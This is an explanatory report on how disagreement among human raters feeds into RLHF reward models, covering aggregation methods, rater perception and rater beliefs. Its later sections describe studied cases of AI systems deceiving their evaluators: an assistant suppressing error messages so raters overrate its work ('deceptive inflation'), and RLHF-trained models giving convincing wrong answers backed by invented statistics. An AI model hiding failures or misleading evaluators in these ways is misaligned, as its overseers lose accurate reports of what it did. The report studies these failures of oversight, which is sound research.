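# Separating what raters perceive from what they prefer in human feedback data

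## How raters' choices train a reward model, and what can differ between raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what makes an output good. They show outputs to raters, also called annotators or labellers, and record which ones the raters prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring outputs, and train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Raters often disagree. Two raters may notice different things in the same answer, or notice the same things but want something different. The training data usually record only which answer won.

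### Collecting the judgments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to large neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

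With language models, raters read instead of watching. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. They also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for a list of labels, such as "gives harmful advice".

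Interfaces for collecting feedback vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, eight-point scales that force a choice, and the thumbs-up button in consumer products. Developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the ratings as side information. Even a graded comparison is usually reduced to which answer won, so "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" both enter the data as a win for A. A win means only that the rater chose one answer over the other, and both may be wrong. Many teams now use AI models instead of human raters to compare answers, partly because human data is so expensive to collect.

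### From comparisons to one score

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in two steps. Give each item i a positive strength p_i, and let the probability that a judge prefers i to j be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Then write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any number, positive or negative. For two answers A and B the result is

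P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap affects the probability, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. In a reward model, a neural network takes the prompt and the answer as input and outputs r. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded comparisons.

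The formula has room for raters to disagree, but only as chance. Christiano and colleagues added a second helping of chance by supposing that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however far apart two clips are. What the formula lacks is a subscript for the rater. There is one r(A) for everyone, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement: developers pool the judgments and fit a single scalar reward. Suppose two thirds of raters choose A. On that pair alone the best-fitting gap is ln 2, about 0.69, whether there were three raters or three thousand, and whatever their reasons. (Some reward models do carry rater-specific terms, which come up near the end of the report.)

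Splits of this size are common. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement for comparisons of summaries.

### Three raters and a wrong dose

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Answer A is short and confident but gives the wrong dose. Answer B is longer, cautious and correct. One rater picks A because she missed the error. A second rater saw the error but picks A because he cares more about brevity. A third picks B. The reward model is trained on two choices for A and one for B, so it gives the answer with the wrong dose a higher score.

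Real people do miss errors in AI answers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 lay people to judge 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. The researchers classified five of the replies as inaccurate, but no clinician checked their classification. The share of participants who accepted an inaccurate reply as accurate ranged from 11% for one about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants found low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers.

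It is less clear whether A's confident tone makes the error harder to catch. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive text, though the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference, but their survey is a weak test because participants thought most of the replies sounded confident however the chatbot phrased them.

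The rater who wants brevity is a more exaggerated example, since few people would knowingly approve a dangerous dose to save some reading, but milder versions of him are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually examined comparisons on which raters had split and found that they often disagreed about how long an answer should be.

### Five things that can differ

*Perception* is what a rater takes an output to be like on each of its attributes, which are qualities that can be judged separately, such as accuracy, length or warmth. Perception here includes comprehension, background knowledge and inference. The rater who missed the error, for example, may have read every digit correctly but not known the right dose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the "lens model" from psychology, in which a reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness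 directly and has to infer it from cues in the text. Inattention may also cause a rater to miss an error, but the evidence for this is thin so far. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how raters read before choosing, found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more.

Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Developers can also change the question through their instructions. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, contractors could still rate a much more helpful answer above a slightly more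 truthful one, but not in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. A contractor who liked A for its brevity could partly justify that choice under the training instructions but not under the evaluation instructions.

*Priorities* are how much each perceived attribute counts in a rater's overall judgment, and whether it counts for or against the response. The same attribute can be a merit to one person and a fault to another. Differences in priorities are the part of rater disagreement that reflects values or tastes. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, while people who asked for longer answers gave it more.

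A *threshold* is the amount of evidence a rater needs before giving a label. Suppose two raters both think there is a 40% chance that A's dose would hurt someone. One ticks "gives harmful advice" when the chance is above 20%, and the other only when it is above 50%. They see the same answer and understand the label the same way, but give opposite labels. Thresholds matter most for yes/no labels and for ties, where a rater must decide how large a difference must be to count. OpenAI at first asked its contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

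The last source of disagreement is *occasion noise*, the variation in one rater's judgment of the same output at different times. It is easy to overlook because most datasets contain only one verdict per rater per item. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored images and then scored them again five months later. The new scores correlated at 0.788 with the same people's earlier scores, compared with 0.673 between different people's scores. Results may differ for chatbot answers or shorter gaps, but some apparent disagreement between raters would evidently occur even if one person did all the rating.

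### The two-stage picture

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, give a compact way to write down where perception and priorities enter. They developed it mainly for AI models acting as judges, with a small study of seven human raters alongside. A judgment has two stages:

output → perceived attributes d_j → overall choice.

The subscript j stands for the rater. The list d_j holds rater j's comparison of A and B on each attribute, for instance +1 if A seems to have more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they seem equal. A second list, w_j, holds the weight that rater j gives each attribute. The probability of choosing A is then

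P(choice of A) = σ(w_j · d_j + b_j),

where w_j · d_j means: multiply each perceived difference by its weight and add up the results. The intercept b_j is a constant lean towards one answer whatever its attributes, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. It is the same S-shaped function σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but the single score gap has given way to something that belongs to the rater.

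With invented weights, two attributes and no constant lean, the three raters look like this:

| Rater | Perceived accuracy of A against B | Perceived brevity of A against B | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | w · d | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 0 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Saw it, cares more about brevity | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Saw it, cares more about accuracy | −1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

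The two raters who favour A are equally likely to choose it but share no priorities. The rater who missed the error has exactly the same priorities as the rater who picks B. This cannot be inferred from the choices on this pair, and a later section shows that, in general, choices alone do not separate the stages.

The other three sources of difference correspond less neatly to terms in the formula. A rater who reads "helpful" as "quick to use" will show a large weight on brevity, so a different reading of the question can look like a different priority. For a yes/no label on a single answer, d_j describes that answer alone and the intercept includes the rater's threshold, so a rater who demands stronger evidence is less likely to say "yes" to any answer. Occasion noise can affect any term, since a tired rater may notice less or care less. The formula also only describes behaviour, and Cao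 and colleagues make the same point about their fitted weights, which predict a judge's choices without showing how the judge arrived at them.

### The PRISM dataset

Studying how raters differ requires data that show who gave each rating. Several of the studies discussed later use one public source, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They first filled in a survey that asked, among other things, how important they found attributes such as factuality, fluency and safety. Each then wrote their own prompts, some on any subject, some about their values and some about a controversial topic.

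Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed the number. Every rating is linked to the participant's pseudonymous identity and profile. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This lets differences between people show, but it also leaves each participant to decide what the question means.

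After a conversation in PRISM, participants judged how well the first answer they had rated highest did on each attribute ("The response was well-written") and how much that attribute had mattered to their choice ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). This comes close to asking for d_j and w_j separately, but it covers only the winning answer, so PRISM doesn't record how the same person perceived the losing answers. PRISM is also limited because participants wrote their own prompts. Two participants seldom judged the same text, so a difference between their ratings may come from the answers as much as from the raters. The models were also told to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a preference for brevity to affect the ratings.

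### Why the cause matters

If the rater who missed the error sees a reliable dosage table, she will probably switch to B. The vote then becomes two to one for B, and the best-fitting score gap moves from 0.69 in A's favour to 0.69 in B's. Her first choice was a mistake by her own standards, and correcting it gives her more of what she wants. The same table won't change the choice of the rater who prefers brevity, because he already knew about the error. He made no mistake, so a developer who decides that his taste should not govern medical answers, as OpenAI in effect did in its evaluation instructions, is deciding whose priorities count.

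The remaining causes need different remedies. When raters interpret "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question. They reserve personalisation, which fits a system to each user's preferences, for genuine differences in values. Averaging over more judgments reduces occasion noise, but it does not correct an error that most raters miss. In that case, more judgments only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Personalisation would be even worse for the rater who missed the error, because a system fitted to her choices would favour answers like A and keep giving her short, confident replies with the wrong dose.

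## The view that disagreement is error around a shared judgment of quality

Most developers combine raters' choices as if one answer really is better and each rater gives a noisy report of which one. Ghafouri and colleagues list among RLHF's unstated assumptions the idea that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. This assumption fits the wrong-dose example well, since answer B is correct whoever is rating, and if one rater misses the error, other raters' votes can outweigh that rater's.

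### Why averaging helps

Suppose five raters compare two answers, one of which is better, and each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing it. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which raters are right. Three raters would reach 78%, and 25 would reach 98%.

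Single judgments are noisy enough that combining several helps. People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, according to research cited in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026). In OpenAI's work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replacing one rater's choice with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The 95% figure is good evidence for the error view, since discussion should not remove most differences in taste. However, people sometimes give way in a discussion, and these researchers shared an idea of what makes a good summary.

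The rise to 77% is also about what independent errors would produce. Two raters who are each right with probability p agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 72% therefore implies that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and agree with an equally accurate researcher 78% of the time. The numbers would be the same if 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary and 17% the other. Averaging finds the summary most raters would choose, but calling it the better summary requires a further assumption.

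Averaging also needs the raters' errors to be independent. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a confident tone hides a mistake. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is now right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach with independent errors. Adding more raters never raises this past about 81%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading comparisons.

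### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for giving reliable raters more weight, even when none of the correct answers are known. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to comparisons of chatbot answers.

Each comparison i has an unknown true label: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each rater j has an error table C^(j), whose entry C^(j)_tk is the probability that she gives label k when the true label is t. The table captures habits as well as overall accuracy. A rater who avoids committing herself, for example, has large entries in the "tie" column. The method then alternates between labels and tables:

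1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and fill in each rater's table by counting how often she gave each label for each true label. Also record π_t, the share of comparisons with true label t.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label. For label t it is proportional to π_t multiplied by C^(j)_tk for every rater j who judged the comparison, where k is the label she gave.
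4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting each comparison fractionally when its label is uncertain.

Suppose that ties are not allowed and both labels are equally common. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, picks A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A has an 80% chance of being better even though two of the three raters picked B. In the next round, the comparison counts as 0.8 of a mistake for each rater who picked B and 0.2 of a mistake for the rater who picked A.

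Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on labels inferred this way, and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters still disagreed. (*Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models give such comparisons score gaps similar to those for clear ones.) On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, ties made up 29% of the inferred labels, up from 12% when raters were weighted equally, and the researchers dropped the ties from training. With one standard training method, one model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most other tests showed gains. These results do not show that the outvoted raters were mistaken, because dropping comparisons that divide people by taste might help a model just as much.

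Their second dataset makes the gains even harder to interpret. It comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which used about 1,000 raters but does not identify them, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the annotation order as if it were one person. The models mostly improved, even though nobody had measured any individual's reliability.

### Reliability weights in a Bradley–Terry model

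The same idea takes one extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater s a reliability β_s between −1 and 1:

P(A over B, for rater s) = σ(β_s (r(A) − r(B))).

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, a rater with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 does so 73% of the time. A rater with β = 0, whom Shejole and colleagues call a spammer, chooses A half the time. One with β = −1, whom they call an adversary, does so only 12% of the time. Much like Dawid–Skene, their algorithm alternates between estimating reliabilities from the current scores and estimating scores from the current reliabilities. In an earlier model, Crowd-BT, a rater sometimes follows the Bradley–Terry formula and sometimes follows it with the scores reversed. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*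 (2016) describes that model as a combination of Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry.

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on questions with known answers. It raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2% when raters judged which of two faces was older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% when they judged which of two passages was harder to read. The people who collected the face data had already removed raters who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the plain model got much worse and theirs held up much better. Reliability weights therefore protect against raters who aren't trying, but add little after raters have been screened. OpenAI similarly found, in its work on summaries, that leaving out workers with low agreement did not improve the reward model.

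Dawid–Skene and the weighted Bradley–Terry model both assume one true answer, or one true score, for everybody. They also assume that raters' errors are independent given that truth. In Dawid–Skene, this independence justifies the multiplication in step 3. If five raters with 70% accuracy all choose A, the odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If the same confident sentence swayed all five, their votes together provide little more evidence than one vote, and the odds should be closer to 2.3 to 1.

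This view also assumes, less obviously, that most raters do better than chance. Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves the weighted formula's predictions unchanged, so the choices alone cannot show whether the larger group tends to pick the better response and the smaller group the worse one, or the reverse.

### How often raters agree

The OpenAI contractors' agreement rates of 72% to 73% date from 2020 and 2022. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a figure from the same period of about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

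Before filtering, recent agreement rates are no higher than earlier ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement falls towards the 50% expected by chance on more personal questions. It averaged 57.6% among the three raters of emotionally sensitive conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026), and 56.0% for judgments of which argument was more persuasive in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026).

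Low agreement is consistent with the error view. Raters who are each right 70% of the time, like the five in the arithmetic above, would agree with one another 58% of the time. A model can also agree with raters more often than they agree with one another. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound, but if the disagreement were independent error, a model that always picked the better report would match an individual expert 83% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, well above the rate at which two humans matched each other.

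Some published agreement figures are much higher because the developers removed disagreement first. HelpSteer2 reports agreement using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For helpfulness ratings, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, kept only the three ratings closest to one another and removed raters who often disagreed with others. It rose to 0.791 after the team also dropped the most disputed answers. By then, the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines probably removed some real confusion, but the figures do not separate that effect from the effect of filtering.

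*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 after similar filtering. It explains that large disagreements suggest either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, and its filter removes both kinds of case.

Agreement also depends on which answers raters get to choose between, because they can't disagree about an option they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they wanted answers to express. But when the researchers sampled four answers from a language model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values.

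### Which tasks have one right answer

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the treatment of disagreement should depend on the task. They place tasks on a range from objective to subjective. "Manifest" content, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, is at the objective end, where a dissenting rater has miscounted. "Latent pattern" content is in the middle. Guidelines can define it, but raters can still reasonably disagree about it, as with an ambiguous picture. "Latent projective" content, such as sexist language, is at the subjective end, and raters can identify it only by drawing on their own experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement at the objective end and preserve it at the subjective end, while accepting that raters make careless mistakes on all kinds of tasks.

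They also warn against forcing agreement. They describe a study in which researchers defined television violence so rigidly that raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) likewise treats agreement as a sensible test when raters report facts or apply the developer's standard, but not when they represent a population's preferences.

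The range is useful, but a single comparison of chatbot answers usually covers more than one point on it. A rater may have to give one verdict on answers that differ both in a drug dose, which is right or wrong, and in tone, which is largely a matter of taste. The experts' judgments of research reports illustrate the difficulty. Their kappa was highest for law, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348. Kraus and Kroll would predict this order, but the gap is modest. The experts disagreed a good deal about legal reports, and they still agreed about arts reports more than chance would explain.

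### The consistent minority

Suppose a fifth of raters prefer short answers. Whenever brevity conflicts with thoroughness, they vote for the shorter answer and are outvoted. Dawid–Skene treats their votes as errors and gives them less weight on every comparison, including questions of fact that they may judge very well. Crowd-BT treats a consistently biased rater as a random one, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, so her votes stop counting. In the model of Shejole and colleagues, if a rater's tastes are opposite to the majority's on most comparisons, her β turns negative and her vote for A becomes evidence that B is better.

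*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested the objection with 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. The groups held different true opinions on some items, and some raters answered at random. As the share of items that divided the groups grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods stayed accurate about the majority's opinions but got steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

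Defenders of a single truth can reply that a richer model of the noise would account for such patterns. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, built a model in which error rates vary with raters' demographic groups. It was 82.5% accurate at identifying whether people were exchanging information in remarks from meetings, compared with 78.6% for a majority vote. But two methods without group terms reached 82.3%, so modeling the groups added little on this task.

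The reply is weaker where the truth is in dispute. In the Wikipedia comments that Liu and colleagues studied, native English speakers labelled 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers labelled 11.8%. Native speakers may catch insults that others miss, or they may need less evidence to call a comment toxic. Signal detection theory, discussed later, addresses this distinction. The model returns one label per comment in either case, and a better fit would not show which group was mistaken.

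Bugakova and colleagues add terms to the model for features that an analyst already knows are irrelevant, such as an item's position on the screen. This works because nobody values an answer for being on the left. The analyst has to decide which features are irrelevant before fitting the model, because if brevity were on the list, the model would treat a preference for short answers as bias.

Ivey and colleagues drop the assumption that all raters share one true label. Their model gives each group its own true label and treats only departures from that label as error. In the simulations, it recovered most of the minority's opinions and stayed accurate about the majority's. Its estimates of individual raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual competence, compared with 0.58 for a comparable single-truth model. But the model requires data on who belongs to which group, and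 it needs many labels to be accurate about small groups. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy about a group making up 30% of raters, while a group making up 10% would have needed more than 15.

With real raters grouped by age, gender, race or education, the model improved predictions of how polite each group would find a text, but made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness. In the offensiveness data, Ivey and colleagues noticed that some raters might object to an encouraging remark because it contained vulgar language. Two people of the same age, gender, race and education can disagree about whether such a remark is offensive, and a model that assumes one truth per group would still count one of them as wrong.

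## The view that raters notice and understand different things

On this view, much of the disagreement between raters comes from unequal information, attention and knowledge. Two raters who want exactly the same thing can still choose different answers because one knows something the other doesn't. For example, one rater may have looked up the dose an answer recommends, or may be able to read a program when the other can only see that it ran.

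On this view, a rater's mistake has a cause, such as a hidden error message or a confident tone, which may mislead one rater every time or all raters at once. The error view treats mistakes as noise.

Raters are likely to miss information because they may have only a few seconds for each judgment and can't see much of what an AI system does when it searches the web or runs software. If this view is right, raters should agree more once they have the same facts. OpenAI's researchers did agree more about the summaries they had discussed, though the error view also predicts this.

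### Scoring what seems to have happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand moved in front of a ball. The human evaluator mistook this for a grasp and gave positive feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally modeled this kind of feedback, which they call feedback under partial observation.

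Let s be what the AI actually did, o what the rater sees of it, and G(s) how much the rater would value s if they knew about it. After seeing o, the rater gives each possible s a probability B(s | o). They then value what they see at its expected worth,

V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s),

and choose between two observations with probability

P(o over o′) = σ(β (V(o) − V(o′))),

where β is a positive number that sets how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with V as the score. Standard training ignores B and credits V to the behaviour itself. If the same behaviour always produces the same observation, then with enough comparisons the reward model learns how good each behaviour looks, which may differ from how good it is.

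In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in it. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The extra penalty for hiding a failure is a variable in their example and is set to 1 here.

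Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant either stopped there, which is worth 1, or failed to install CUDA and hid the failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at −2. A failure shown in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and a success is worth 11.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
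|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, although the rater dislikes it. The rater isn't especially gullible, since they thought a quiet log was as likely as not to conceal a failure. Training would stop favouring hidden errors only if the rater were more than five sixths sure of this. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant gains by making the rater overestimate its work.

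A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best choice, worth 1, but to the rater it looks worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and reporting any errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because nothing is hidden. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that fails 90% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if this kind of training selects a worse behaviour over the truly best one, the worse behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

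The model has a single evaluator, but it also shows how two raters can disagree. Suppose one rater is 50% suspicious and another is 90% suspicious, with β = 1, and both compare the quiet log with one that reports a failure. The first rater values the quiet log at −2 and the failure report at −4, and picks the quiet log 88% of the time. The second values the quiet log at −4.4 and the failure report at −4, and picks the quiet log 40% of the time. Their choices differ even though they see the same logs and agree on the value of each outcome.

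To address this, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes attributing each rating to what the rater believed had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The assistant then behaved correctly in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, whose numbers are in the table above, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm could not learn from the feedback that the rater valued these two outcomes equally.

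With real raters, a developer would also have to find out what each rater believed. Nobody forms beliefs about every step of a long task, so the 2025 proposal instead describes a belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. This list is close to the perceived attributes, d_j, in the two-stage picture.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters may agree about what an AI has done but disagree about what it can do next. Researchers usually model a rater as judging an action by its reward, or by how well things would go if the AI acted perfectly from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption that the AI will act perfectly with the rater's own belief about the AI's abilities.

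They illustrate this with a choice between a risky action and a safe one. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge or stay where it is. Crossing is worth 10, falling off costs 10 and staying is worth 0. If a rater thinks the robot will cross successfully with probability q, stepping onto the bridge is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is positive only when q is above one half, also the threshold in Dandekar and colleagues' example. A rater who puts q at 80% values the risky action at 6, and one who puts it at 30% values it at −4. The second rater's choice looks like a taste for caution. In fact both want the robot across, and both would be equally sorry to see it fall.

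Training can go wrong when raters assume that the AI will perform perfectly, though the assumption might seem sensible because training is supposed to improve the AI. If the robot never succeeds more than 30% of the time, labels that assume perfection will train it to cross the bridge, at an average loss of 4 per attempt. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that assuming a perfect AI often led to worse behaviour than a more realistic belief did. They also prove that the performance lost in training has a limit, which depends on the gap between the rater's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs.

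They then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices by giving groups of 46 people different impressions of how capable an AI agent was. The groups' preferences differed significantly after this simple intervention, so a developer could probably remove some disagreement by telling every rater what the system can do. Similarly, two raters might disagree about whether a chatbot should give a direct diagnosis or recommend a doctor because they have different ideas of how well it diagnoses.

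### Confident wording

The best-known experiments on how presentation changes perceived accuracy date from 2023 and 2024, and used models far weaker than current ones. In the earlier of them, Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers then checked about 300 of the texts themselves. Leaving out texts in which the model refused the request, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

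| Style of the text | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the texts became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and nearly all of them passed an attention check. The cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors, but this does not explain why crowdworkers missed so many in the assertive ones. The main weakness is that the crowdworkers were judged against the researchers' own ratings. The researchers had designed the experiment, and they concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

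The crowdworkers were answering a question of fact, so a preference for confident prose should not have affected their answers. Overall quality scores are harder to interpret. Their correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness could mean that confidence hid errors or that people liked the confident tone.

In a separate experiment, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. The raters may not have noticed the errors, or may not have minded them. Another group, who had to look for errors before scoring quality, gave scores that matched the errors more closely. This suggests that inattention partly explains the small effect of errors in the first group, although one person's two ratings of the same text tend to correlate anyway.

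The closest later test, Denecke and Gabarron's survey of health replies, was too weak to settle how large the effect is with current models.

### Persuasive answers and too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF itself makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks were paid more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

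RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made evaluators more likely to approve their work. Wen and colleagues measured the change in approval on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

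The evaluators kept trying, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training than on earlier ones. The models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training, but afterwards they were consistent and backed by invented statistics. The later programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the official ones.

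Much of this may have come from flaws in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct.

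When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. They still think training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers more than it weakens the evidence about the evaluators. People did accept many more wrong answers when the arguments were better made. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely on the model's account of it. Two evaluators who wanted the same thing could disagree because only one of them happened to read the right paragraph.

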